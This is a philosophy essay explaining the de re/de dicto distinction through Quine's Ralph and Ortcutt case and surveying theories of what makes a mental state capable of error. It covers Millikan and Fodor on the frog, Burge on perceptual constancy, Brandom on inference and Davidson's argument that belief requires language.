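# De re and de dicto representation, and whether systems that behave alike share an ontology

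## De re, de dicto and ontology: the basic distinctions

*De re* and *de dicto* are Latin labels ("about the thing" and "about what is said") for two ways of reporting what someone believes, wants or fears. A de re ascription specifies which thing the mental state is about, and it stays true when the reporter calls that thing by another name. A de dicto ascription specifies how the subject thinks of the thing, so changing the name can make it false. Philosophers developed the distinction for people, who can say what they think, and it is harder to apply to a dog, an infant or a machine.

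In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog has chased a cat up a tree and stands underneath, barking at the branches. Couto (2022), writing on Donald Davidson's view of animal minds, expects most people to agree that the dog thinks the cat may be up there. The dog's state is presumably about the tree and the cat. If the tree is also the oldest in the street, then the state is about the oldest tree in the street, whether or not the dog has any idea of age or of streets. But "the oldest tree in the street" is plainly wrong as an account of how the dog conceives the tree, and even "tree" may credit the dog with too much. Couto illustrates the difficulty with Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. It sounds natural to say that Fido believes his owner is home and absurd to say that he believes the President is home, yet both phrases refer to the same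 man, and both reports explain the wagging equally well. David Armstrong proposed reporting animal beliefs de re, which leaves open how the animal itself thinks of the object.

### Ralph and Ortcutt

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, supplied the standard human case. He considered the sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which has two readings:

- De dicto: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
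- De re: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x such that". On the first reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as most people do. On the second, he suspects a particular person of being a spy. Formally, the readings differ only in whether the quantifier is inside or outside "believes that". Quine called them notional and relational, and he drew the same distinction for wanting. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may want only "relief from slooplessness". Spanish marks the difference with the mood of the verb. *Procuro un perro que habla* means that I am looking for a particular talking dog, while *procuro un perro que hable* means that any talking dog would do.

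Quine then raised a problem for his own second form. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired man, a fairly prominent member of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He believes this man is not a spy. Ralph does not know that the two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. He has seen Ortcutt under two *guises*, or ways in which the same thing can appear to a subject.

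The substitution test is to replace an expression in a true report with another expression for the same thing and see whether the report can become false. Suppose the man in the brown hat is also the man seen at the beach, but Ralph does not know this. "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "The man seen at the beach is a spy" must have the same truth value, because they are about the same man. In a belief report, the replacement can change the truth value. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true, but "Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy" is false. This report is therefore de dicto, and the context after "believes that" is, in Quine's phrase, referentially opaque. If the description is moved outside the belief clause, the replacement no longer matters. "The man in the brown hat is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy" and "The man seen at the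 beach is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy" are both true, so this report is de re.

The verdict "false" in the middle of the test rests mostly on what Ralph says, since he will sincerely deny that Ortcutt is a spy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* states the principles behind such verdicts, using the example of Lois Lane, who thinks that Superman is strong and Clark Kent is not. Someone who sincerely and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses, and someone who denies it or withholds acceptance does not. Neither principle helps us decide what a dog believes, because dogs don't use sentences.

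Ralph also believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy, so by the same reasoning he believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Both de re reports are true, but together they seem to imply that Ralph, a sensible man, contradicts himself. Quine avoided this by treating de re belief as a three-place relation among a believer, an attribute and an object. Ralph believes *being a spy* of Ortcutt, and he believes *not being a spy* of Ortcutt, but it does not follow that he believes *being a spy and not being a spy* of Ortcutt.

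Modal logic makes it clearer why the test works, and also where it runs into difficulty. In the standard treatment that Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, sets out, "Ralph believes that φ" becomes □φ, which is true when φ holds in every possible world compatible with what Ralph believes. Let S mean "is a spy", b "the man in the brown hat" and m "the man seen at the beach". Then the two reports are:

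- De dicto: □S(b)
- De re: ∃x (x = b ∧ □S(x))

In the first, b picks out whoever wears the hat in each world. The identity b = m holds in the actual world, but b and m pick out different men in the worlds that fit Ralph's beliefs, so □S(b) can be true while □S(m) is false. In the second, b picks out a man only in the actual world, where m picks out the same man, and the variable x then refers to him in every world. Substituting m for b therefore cannot change the truth value. But Ralph's two de re beliefs now require Ortcutt to be both a spy and not a spy in every world compatible with what Ralph believes. That is impossible, so the analysis makes Ralph's beliefs inconsistent when he simply doesn't know that the two men are the same. Aloni's remedy is to evaluate a report relative to a way of identifying people, which the context of the conversation supplies. On that view, even a de re report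 depends a little on how somebody picks out the man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three senses in which writers use the labels: syntactic (does a quantifier or term outside the belief verb govern a pronoun inside it?), semantic (does substitution preserve truth?) and metaphysical (does the report attribute a property directly to the object?). The three usually classify a report the same way, but not on the theory that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. On that theory, "Sally believes that Bill is happy" is syntactically de dicto but semantically de re, because replacing "Bill" with another of his names preserves truth. The semantic sense is the useful one for questions about how a subject conceives things.

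### Exportation

*Exportation* is the step from "Ralph believes that the so-and-so is a spy" to "Ralph believes of the so-and-so that he is a spy." Quine in 1956 thought it valid in general, but it can make de re belief too easy to acquire. Suppose Ralph believes that there are finitely many spies and that no two have exactly the same height. He concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. If exportation is always valid, there is now someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, even though he reached his conclusion by reasoning alone.

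In a 1969 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, David Kaplan rejected this step but still wanted to explain de re belief as a special case of de dicto belief. Roughly, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if Ralph accepts some proposition containing a representation that really is *of* Ortcutt and is vivid enough. The description "the shortest spy" does not meet both conditions.

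Latitudinarians keep the reduction and drop the proviso. Chisholm (1976), in *Knowledge and Belief*, gave the definition that a person attributes a property to x if he accepts a proposition that implies x to have it. In practice, any description that fits x and can fit only one thing at a time is enough. Chisholm tested this on a case adapted from Ernest Sosa. A lieutenant says that the shortest man in the platoon should go first, unaware that a new man, Shorty, has just joined and is now the shortest. The sergeant tells Shorty, "The Lieutenant believes it is best that you go first." Sosa counts the sergeant's report as true. Chisholm, although he had formulated the view, sided with Shorty, who could reply that the lieutenant does not even know he exists. Chisholm concluded, roughly, that the report was good enough for the parade ground but that the lieutenant had no belief directed upon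 Shorty.

In "Belief De Re" (1977), Tyler Burge rejected the reduction of de re belief to de dicto belief. He agreed with Quine that de re belief is a relation to the object that no de dicto belief captures. He also argued that de re belief is the more basic of the two, because a subject whose only contact with things was through complete descriptions of them could not have beliefs at all.

Hintikka and Quine had suggested that to have a de re belief about a person, the believer must know, or at least have an opinion about, who that person is. In *The Objective Dimension of Believing De Re*, Kvart (1992) replied with the example of a woman who sees a stranger running off with her purse. She plainly believes of him that he took it. If a friend who also saw the theft asks whether she has any idea who he is, she must answer no. If the friend was looking the other way, she can point and answer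 "Yes, there he is!" Her belief about the thief is the same in both cases. Kvart also rejected vividness as a condition, because a bird enthusiast and his companion may look equally long at the same bird and form images of very different richness, yet both have beliefs about that bird. He replaced these conditions with a relation of reference that is partly causal. If he is even roughly right, a dog staring up at a tree is better placed than the lieutenant as far as contact with the object goes, but whether the dog has any belief about the tree is a further question.

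### Why "de re" does not mean "mere discrimination"

A de re belief report attributes a belief to an animal, not just a response to a thing. People often confuse the two because "The dog is barking at the oak" and "The dog believes of the oak that the cat is up it" both keep their truth value when "the oak" is replaced with another term for the same tree. Surviving substitution is therefore no sign of belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise.

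The fuller version of Malcolm's story, quoted in a summary of Davidson on the website Notes from the Wired, illustrates this. The cat runs at an oak, swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the turn and paws at the trunk of the oak. Reported de re, the dog believes of the oak that the cat is up it, and that belief is false. A *discriminative response*, meaning behaviour that varies reliably with some feature of the world, whatever produces it, can be late or useless, but it cannot be false. Ralph's de re belief is like the dog's in this respect, because he believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and he is wrong if Ortcutt is not one. Chisholm even doubted that a person could sort his own beliefs into de re and de dicto by examining them, in the way that he can tell his beliefs from his desires.

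So whether a report specifies how the subject conceives of a thing is a separate question from whether the subject's state is *truth-evaluable*, meaning that it presents things as being a certain way and so can be true or false. Choosing a de re report doesn't settle whether the state is truth-evaluable. Couto draws a similar distinction, taken from Jamieson, between the claim that many creatures without language think and the claim that nobody can reliably characterise what they think. One can accept both. She also warns that describing an animal as having beliefs may let us predict its behaviour very well even if the description isn't literally true.

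Quine wrote that we can describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence that the mouse "fears true", much as we can describe a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. The description does not imply that the mouse knows English, just as "clockwise" does not imply that there were clocks. But he conceded that the boundary between creatures that believe and creatures that do not quite believe is vague and obscure. Neither his notation nor the idea of a proposition alone makes it more precise. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that theorists have taken the object of belief to be a sentence, a set of possible worlds or a state of affairs, and only the first of these looks linguistic.

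### The ontology of a system

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. The ontology of a *system* is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations into which its representations divide the world. It may include things that do not exist. In Quine's example, Ctesias is hunting unicorns. Neither unicorns nor griffins exist, so the two classes have the same members, yet a man can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. A list of the actual objects that his mental states are about would miss this difference.

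An ontology also includes a way of counting. Ralph counts two men where his better-informed neighbours count one. His error is in *individuation*, which means treating something as one thing, distinct from others and the same over time. The error is local, since Ralph shares the kind *man* with everybody else. The dog could differ from us more deeply. It might have no category of trees, only one of places that cats escape to, which would include the oak, the shed roof and the garden wall. This difference would not be apparent from a de re report. "The dog believes of the oak that the cat is up it" uses the reporter's noun, and can be true even if nothing in the dog's head corresponds to "oak" or "tree". Two systems can therefore have states about the same objects and yet divide the world differently. In discussing how to translate an unknown language, Quine later asked whether such a difference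 would have to show in behaviour.

### Grades of behavioural likeness

*Behavioural equivalence* means giving the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated range of inputs, so two systems can be equivalent over one range but not over another. The loosest kind of behavioural likeness is being *similar on sampled tasks*. Two systems that each name 90 out of 100 photographs correctly are similar in this sense, even if their mistakes fall on different photographs and they therefore disagree about 20 of the 100.

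Systems that are *identical on all tested inputs* may agree only because of which inputs were tested. For example, the rules "return x" and "return x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)" agree on 1, 2 and 3, but on 4 the first returns 4 and the second returns 10.

Being *identical on all possible inputs* is a far stronger condition. If the inputs are unlimited, no series of trials can establish it, although a proof can for some computer programs. Two systems that meet this condition may still work differently. For example, one program sorts a list of numbers by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, and another by splitting the list in two, sorting each half and merging the results. Both return the same sorted list whatever numbers they are given.

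Finally, systems may be *alike also in errors, timing, learning and transfer to new tasks*. The sorting programs differ in timing, since the swapping method is much slower on long lists. This likeness draws on evidence of how a system reaches its outputs and what it does with new information, not just on more inputs than the previous one. Two systems can be fairly alike in these ways and still give different answers to many questions.

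Transfer bears most directly on ontology. Ralph and a neighbour who knows that the man in the brown hat is the man seen at the beach might give the same answers to many questions about where each man has been and what he wore. But if both learn that the man seen at the beach has broken his leg, the neighbour will expect the man in the brown hat to limp, and Ralph will not.

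## What a state needs, beyond discrimination, to be true or false

Donald Davidson argued that telling aspects of the world apart, and acting differently in different circumstances, cannot be enough for belief, because "a snail or a periwinkle does this" (quoted in Couto). A snail discriminates in this way when it pulls in its tentacles at a touch and crawls towards lettuce, but few people would say it believes there is lettuce ahead.

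In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson made a related point with a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about engineering and sees the missile turn to follow an aeroplane may have no better explanation than that it wants to destroy the plane and believes this course will do it. Davidson allows that the observer may be justified in saying so, but the explanation is still false. We know better because we know that people with that desire and those beliefs designed the missile, and because it lacks the range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. Animals are a harder case because many of them behave much more like us, and we often have no better explanation of what they do.

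Philosophers have proposed several things that a state might need, beyond discrimination, to be true or false. The least demanding proposal is that the state must have a function it can fail to perform, and the most demanding is that its owner must understand that the state could be wrong.

### A function that allows error

One simple idea is that an inner state is about whatever causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter by Robert Cummins on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, sets out the version that Fodor called the crude causal theory. In this version, a mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol. The theory has two problems. Some things that are not cats cause the symbol for cats, and many cats never cause it. Fodor called the first problem the *disjunction problem*.

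The usual illustration is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve and found some that responded strongly to small dark objects moving across the field of view. A frog will flick out its tongue at such an object whether it is a fly or a lead pellet. Call the state that triggers the snap F. It is tempting to say that when a pellet causes F, the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly. But there are two candidates for what F means:

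- If F means *fly*, then F is false when a pellet causes it.
- If F means *fly or pellet*, then F is true when a pellet causes it.

On the crude causal theory, F represents *fly or pellet*, because pellets reliably cause F too. If beads and shadows also set off the snap, F's content includes them as well. Every apparent error then counts as a correct representation, so F can never be false, and the theory can't account for states that can be true or false.

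Fred Dretske first proposed, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Besides, a pellet would have caused the state during that period if one had turned up. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued instead that learning gives a state its function. When a bird eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick, the inner state that monarchs produce in it comes to control avoidance because it indicates monarchs. Indicating monarchs is then the state's function, so the state misrepresents when a harmless butterfly with similar markings sets it off. This gives the bird something close to a belief. The frog has less, because evolution rather than its own experience wired its snap.

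Ruth Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), looked at the parts of the animal that use the state. The tongue and stomach were selected because they fed frogs, and F helps them do so only when there is food where the tongue lands. On her account, F therefore means something like *frog food there*. When a pellet triggers F, F is false even though the frog's eye is working perfectly.

It matters that nothing in the frog has broken. Gozzano (2007), in *The Beliefs of Mute Animals*, contrasts a gauge that detects water in a tank with Malcolm's dog at the foot of the wrong tree. The gauge can be wrong only if a part malfunctions, and then it needs repair. When the dog is wrong, its eyes and brain may be working properly, and it needs more information instead. The frog falls somewhere between them, because it doesn't need repair but it isn't obvious that information would help.

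Fodor was not satisfied with any appeal to natural selection. In a frog's ordinary surroundings, almost all the small dark moving things are flies, so a frog that snaps at small dark moving things eats about as well as one that snaps at flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the rival hypothesis that selection favoured frogs whose eyes locate black dots, and that these frogs got flies because flies look like black dots. Fodor's point is a version of the substitution test. "Selection favoured snapping at flies" stays true when we replace "flies" with another description that fits the same things in the frog's environment. A report about selection is like a de re report in this respect, and it leaves open how the frog's state presents its object.

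Elliott Sober offered a partial answer with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves until only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their size, not their colour, lets them through. So substitution can fail in a report about what selection is *for*. The answer is only partial because two properties of flies affect the frog. Being small, dark and in motion triggers its eye, and being nutritious keeps it alive. On Millikan's theory, nutrition is the property that matters for content. Karen Neander, who also explains content by biological function, chose being small, dark and in motion, so on her view a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly.

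Fodor's own solution does not appeal to biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to *Psychosemantics* (1987) and a refined version of 1990. Suppose that horses cause the symbol "horse" in someone, and so do cows on dark nights. Cows cause it only by looking like horses, so if horses stopped causing it, cows would too. But horses would still cause it if cows stopped, perhaps because of better lighting. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. Roughly, a symbol means X if Xs cause it and every other cause depends on that link, while the link to Xs does not depend on the others. By this test, the frog's F again means the dot. If all flies turned white, they would no longer cause F but pellets still would, so the link to pellets does not depend on the link to flies.

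Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), broadened the notion of function. A system has what he calls a task function when it achieves an outcome robustly, in varied circumstances, and when natural selection, learning or the organism's survival has stabilised that behaviour. The content of an inner state is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. For the frog, that condition is probably that something edible is at a certain place, since a correlation with dots helps to feed the frog only because dots are usually edible. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in such cases. He limits the theory to representations in the parts of a system that process information, and does not offer it as an account of belief.

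All theories that rely on history have to deal with Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy walks home and talks as the man would, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's account its states have no functions and no content. Many people find that absurd. The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports Millikan and David Papineau's reply that they are proposing an empirical theory of what representation is, and that intuitions about fantastic cases are weak evidence against it. Shea can reduce the problem, because on his account Swampman would begin to acquire functions as soon as he began to learn. But when Swampman leaves the swamp, he and the man are behaviourally equivalent, so we could not determine by testing behaviour which of them has states that can be false.

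A historical function may be enough for error but not for belief. Murphy, in a teaching page titled *Donald Davidson*, describes the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps carry off its pollen when they try to mate with it. On Millikan's theory the wasp's state is false, as the frog's is. Murphy denies that the wasp has any belief, because nothing in its life separates mating as an end in itself from mating in order to have offspring. A man who mistook a plant for a woman would be different, because he could have known it was a plant and not cared.

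Philosophers disagree about whether any of these theories succeeds even on its own terms. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which three philosophers linked to Rutgers University said that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought the theories had made important progress. For the frog, at least, they have narrowed the candidates to two or three, which the crude causal theory could not do.

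### Perceptual constancy

In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson distinguished two ways in which the cause of a state is ambiguous. One concerns width, or how much of the total cause matters, as in the choice between fly and dot. The other concerns distance, or how far back in the causal chain to look. Light from the fly reaches the frog's retina, which sends signals down the optic nerve that cause F. The pattern of light on the retina is a more dependable cause of F than any fly, so we need a reason to say that F is about something in the pond and not about that pattern.

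Tyler Burge, who had defended the priority of de re belief in the 1970s, gave an answer in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that distinguishes *sensory registration* from *perception*. A state registers a stimulus if it varies with the stimulus and has the function of doing so. Bacteria register chemicals this way, and plants register light. Perception requires more, and its main sign is *constancy*, the capacity to represent a feature of an object as the same while the sensory stimulation it causes changes.

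Size is a simple example. The angle θ that an object takes up in the visual field is roughly its size s divided by its distance d, so θ ≈ s/d. A fly 1 cm long at 20 cm and a beetle 2 cm long at 40 cm both take up an angle of about 0.05 radians. A system that responds only to θ treats them alike. If the system can also estimate distance, for example by comparing the views from its two eyes, it can respond to θ × d, which gives the size. It can then tell the fly from the beetle although their images are equally large, and it still treats the fly as the same size when the fly moves away and its image shrinks. The system's state now tracks the insect's size, which no single property of the light at the eye matches.

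This also allows a new kind of mistake. If a lens in front of the animal makes the beetle appear to be 20 cm away, the system still receives 0.05 radians, multiplies by 20 and arrives at 1 cm. It is then wrong about the beetle's size, even though it registered the light correctly.

Burge thinks this kind of error differs from failure of function. An animal that bolts at every passing shadow may be wrong about hawks nine times in ten and still be doing what selection favours, because missing one hawk would do it far more harm than nine needless dashes. Its alarm system functions well even though it is usually inaccurate. Millikan can reply that something can have a function it rarely performs, as a sperm has the function of fertilising an egg although almost every sperm fails. On her view, the alarm performs its full function only on the one occasion in ten when there is a hawk. It is hard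 to see what observation would decide between them, because they agree about everything the animal does.

Many animals meet Burge's constancy requirement, including mammals, bees and jumping spiders. A snail can follow a smell gradient without meeting it, and a thermostat does not meet it. Frogs probably do. In the 1960s David Ingle found evidence that frogs choose prey by its real size over a range of distances, not just by its image size. But constancy does not narrow the range of things that can trigger the frog's response. A fly and a pellet of the same size at the same distance are alike in every respect that the frog's eye can measure, so a frog with perfect size constancy would still snap at both.

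A sceptic can also object that constancy is easy to build. An engineer could connect a camera to a range-finder and program it to compute θ × d in one line of code, but most people would hesitate to say that the device perceives beetles. Burge requires perception to belong to the whole individual and not just to a component, but it is then hard to say what counts as an individual.

A perception may not be true or false in the strict sense. Burge describes perceptions as accurate or inaccurate and reserves "true" and "false" for states with the structure of a proposition, such as beliefs. A spider's perception of a fly's size can be true or false only in a looser sense that includes accuracy. To *judge* that the fly is small, the spider would need a state with propositional structure.

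### A place in inference

Robert Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any human observer. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) and earlier work, he argues that a person who says "That's red" differs from the parrot in knowing what follows from the claim and what the claim follows from. If a ball is red, it is coloured and it isn't green, and if it is scarlet, it is red. The parrot has the response without any of these connections. Brandom compares it with a lump of iron, which rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. The iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, but nobody would say that it applies the concept *wet*.

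*The Emergence of Thought* describes a similar animal, a mouse with suitable vocal cords whose owner trains it to say "cheese". Davidson thought the word would have no meaning when the mouse said it, because words and thoughts have content only in a rich context of other words and thoughts. He added that infants utter their first words in much the same way, and that they would never acquire a language if they didn't.

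When a state has a place in inference, an error in it can show up as a conflict with other states. Suppose a white ball lies under a red lamp, and the parrot and the person both say "That's red." When the person learns about the lamp and sees the ball by daylight, she takes the remark back, because a ball cannot be both white all over and red all over. Nothing the parrot does conflicts with its squawk. The trainer can call the squawk wrong and withhold the biscuit, but the standard of correctness is the trainer's.

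This is hard to test, because a patient trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to shake its head at "green". Each would be one more trained response, and the parrot could match a competent speaker on every question the trainer had thought of. The two should differ on combinations that nobody has trained. A competent speaker who learns that scarlet things fade in sunlight can work out that the scarlet curtain will fade there, and that some red things will too.

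Few systems meet Brandom's own version of the requirement. He holds that making a claim is a move in a social practice in which people make commitments, ask each other for reasons and keep track of who is entitled to what. Dogs and young babies do not take part in this practice. A weaker version could require inference but not conversation. A creature's states would then only need to combine to produce new states, as when an animal combines two things it learned separately and acts on the result.

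According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Jonathan Bennett argued in 1976 that animals cannot infer one belief from another. On his view, Fido may believe that the cat is in the tree and also that an animal is in the tree, but he cannot infer the second belief from the first. Bennett reasoned that if animals drew any inferences, they would draw them from every belief they have, which is absurd. The premise is doubtful, since people draw conclusions from some of their beliefs but hold others for years without drawing any.

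Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, builds on this unevenness, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that hold only in particular contexts. An ape might draw a conclusion about a rival in its group that it couldn't draw about anything else. She agrees that a creature has reasons of its own only if it can make mistakes and its states are coherent to some extent. But she denies that this requires *inferential promiscuity*, the ability to combine any belief with any other. If she is right, the demand for inference comes in degrees, and whether dogs meet it may have no simple yes-or-no answer. Gozzano says much the same about concepts. His own concept of an atom differs greatly from a physicist's, and his four-year-old son may have no more than the idea of a constituent part. No one has said convincingly how many of the physicist's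 inferences a person must be able to draw to count as thinking about atoms.

### A grasp of one's own possible error

Davidson asked for more than any of these. He held that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. His argument covers every *propositional attitude*, that is, belief, desire, intention, fear and any other state whose content we report with a clause such as "that the cat went up the oak". Roskies, who calls it his Master Argument, reconstructs it in three premises and a conclusion:

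1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitude has language.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Davidson supported premise 1 with a separate argument that every attitude depends on a network of beliefs. His critics mostly don't challenge that premise, but they dispute the other two.

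#### From surprise to the concept of belief

Davidson argues for premise 2 with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. According to Davidson, surprise requires the man to notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and not merely to change his belief. To notice the contrast, he must think that his earlier belief was false, and he can't think that without the concept of a belief. A creature without beliefs could be startled but not surprised. Davidson then claims that having any belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that any creature with such a stock must be open to surprises of this kind. He claims only that a thinker must be able to think about some of its beliefs, not that all thinking is self-conscious.

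Davidson's coin example supports the step from surprise to the concept of belief better than the step from belief to surprise. Anyone who believes there is a coin in his pocket may change his mind. It doesn't follow that he must be able to notice the change, and Davidson offers little support for that claim beyond its plausibility.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Carruthers's account of surprise. In this account, a mechanism in the head receives two contents, *there is a coin in my pocket* and *there is no coin in my pocket*. It detects that they conflict and triggers reactions such as widened eyes, heightened alertness and attention to the empty pocket. Surprise is the awareness of these reactions. The mechanism compares what the man believes, but it doesn't need the information that he believes it. If Carruthers is right, a creature can revise its beliefs and be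 surprised without having any concept of belief, and premise 2 is unsupported.

#### Triangulation

Premise 3 depends on what the concept of belief involves. Davidson took it to be the concept of a state that can be true or false, so that anyone who has it also has the idea of a reality independent of their beliefs. Talking to other people would be enough to show that a creature has this idea, because two speakers can disagree only if they have in mind the same subject matter and notion of truth. But Davidson needed to show that there is no other way to acquire this idea. He admitted that he didn't know how, and offered an analogy instead.

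Davidson thought that our sense of objectivity comes from something like *triangulation*. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it was. If he were free to move, he could take a bearing from each end of a base line and find where the lines cross. In Davidson's version, two creatures stand at the ends of the base line. Each responds to the object and to the other's responses, and language forms the line between them.

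Triangulation also settles what a state is about. When a child learns the word "table", light, nerve signals and the table all help to cause the child's response. Davidson selects the table because the causes of the child's response and the causes of the teacher's response converge there. Burge solves this problem of distance with constancy, but Davidson's solution is social and requires a second creature, which a frog alone in a pond does not have.

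Murphy illustrates this with two monkeys of the same species. Both scream when they see a lion, and each learns to treat the other's scream as a sign of one. One evening, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as it would to a gazelle. The other monkey can now observe a mistaken response. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never come to think that it had made one. Davidson did not believe that such a triangle was enough. He found triangles of this kind in schools of fish, and in monkeys with different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, but denied that any of these animals have beliefs. He held that the triangle makes the idea of error possible, but that a creature also needs language to have that idea.

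Davidson also discussed a harder case from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on earth, has no language and never meets another creature, while observers watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it flat. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but complained that Weiss's vocabulary begged the question. Davidson had to dispute some part of Weiss's account, because if Arthur is surprised, he has the concept of belief without a language or a companion, and premise 3 is false.

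#### Roskies on "the concept of belief"

Roskies argues that the premises look true only because "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them. She distinguishes three senses:

- *Robust:* the concept that psychologists test for when they ask whether a child understands that someone else can have a false belief about where a toy is.
- *Deflationary:* an understanding that the way the world is can differ from the way one takes it to be.
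- *Intermediate:* the ability to attribute representational states to oneself and others, without a full understanding of false belief.

Premise 2 is hard to accept in the robust sense. In the traditional findings, children pass the false-belief test at about four, but a child of two or three who says "I want the green monkey!" plainly has desires and beliefs. Some later studies suggest that infants pass a version of the test before they can talk. If those studies are right, premise 3 fails in this sense instead. Roskies thinks premise 3 is false in the deflationary sense, because infants and monkeys show surprise when objects behave unexpectedly. The evidence is less clear for the intermediate sense, but she finds no argument in Davidson that believing requires this ability. A reader who takes premise 2 in the deflationary sense and premise 3 in the robust sense may find both plausible,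 but the argument is then invalid because the two premises concern different abilities.

Her use of infant surprise is the part of her argument most open to challenge. Experimenters measure how long an infant looks, and Davidson could say that the infant is merely startled. Carruthers's mechanism strengthens this objection, since it would produce long looks in a creature with no concept of belief in any sense. But the mechanism doesn't help Davidson's own argument, which needs surprise to reveal that concept. If surprise requires only a detector of conflicting contents, premise 2 lacks support. If it requires the concept of belief and infants really are surprised, premise 3 is false. Davidson's remaining option is to hold that surprise requires the concept and that no creature without language is ever surprised, which is close to what he set out to prove.

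Roskies also sees no reason why triangulation should require speech, since two creatures could triangulate on an object by acting on it together. She further objects that before I can use another creature to discover that there is a world outside my mind, I must already take that creature to be part of such a world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection from Robert Lurz. Davidson's other arguments show at most that we are not *justified* in attributing beliefs to animals without language. We still attribute beliefs to them based on what they do. An animal might attribute beliefs to another animal on the same basis, and for triangulation it wouldn't matter whether the animal was justified.

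#### Denial or scepticism?

Couto thinks most of this criticism is aimed at a claim Davidson never made. On her reading, he held that we could never confirm that animals without language have thoughts, not that they have none. She can cite passages in which he says he is not arguing that monkeys lack intentions or beliefs, and that his considerations suggest only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". The premise he admitted he could not prove also fits her reading.

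Couto illustrates the view with vervet monkeys. Young vervets give alarm calls to the wrong animals, and adults appear to correct them. Couto holds that we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the young monkeys follow a rule or merely come to conform to one. Perhaps the adults only react and the young only adjust, without any grasp of error. Davidson compared the toilet training of a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. In both cases the behaviour improves without anyone thereby learning what a mistake is.

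Couto's reading is hard to sustain as an account of what Davidson believed. In *Rational Animals* Davidson writes that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and in *The Emergence of Thought* he says that dogs have no beliefs or other propositional attitudes and do not form judgements. Both statements are denials. Couto is more convincing about what Davidson's argument supports, because an argument that rests on an unproved premise can't justify a denial. It is less clear that the argument supports lasting scepticism, which would require a further reason to think that speech is the only evidence that could ever count. Davidson himself treated surprise, which a creature could show without speaking, as a sign of thought.

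In the same essay he remarked that we have many vocabularies for mindless nature and one for thought, but none for what comes between. Function, constancy and limited inference can be read as attempts to supply one. They don't strictly build on one another, since a theorem-proving program draws inferences without perceiving anything. They also differ in how much observation they require.

### What each requirement predicts

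| Requirement | What it adds to discrimination | Which systems pass | Observable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function that allows error (Dretske, Millikan, Shea) | A job that the state can fail to do | The frog and the wasp for Millikan; learners for Dretske; not Swampman at first | None at a given moment, since an exact copy without a history behaves identically. Where learning gives the state its function, the record of training is evidence. |
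| Perceptual constancy (Burge) | A state that follows the object and not the stimulation at the senses | Many animals, including bees and jumping spiders | The response stays the same when the image changes but the object does not. Misleading cues to distance produce predictable errors about size. |
| A place in inference (Brandom) | Consequences, incompatibilities and supporting reasons | Speakers, for Brandom; some animals in limited contexts, for Hurley | New information about one thing changes responses to others without further training. |
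| A grasp of one's own possible error (Davidson) | The idea that one's belief may be false | Creatures with language, for Davidson; perhaps infants and monkeys, for Roskies | The creature treats an earlier judgement as mistaken, and does not merely respond differently next time. Surprise would show this only if we could tell it from being startled. |

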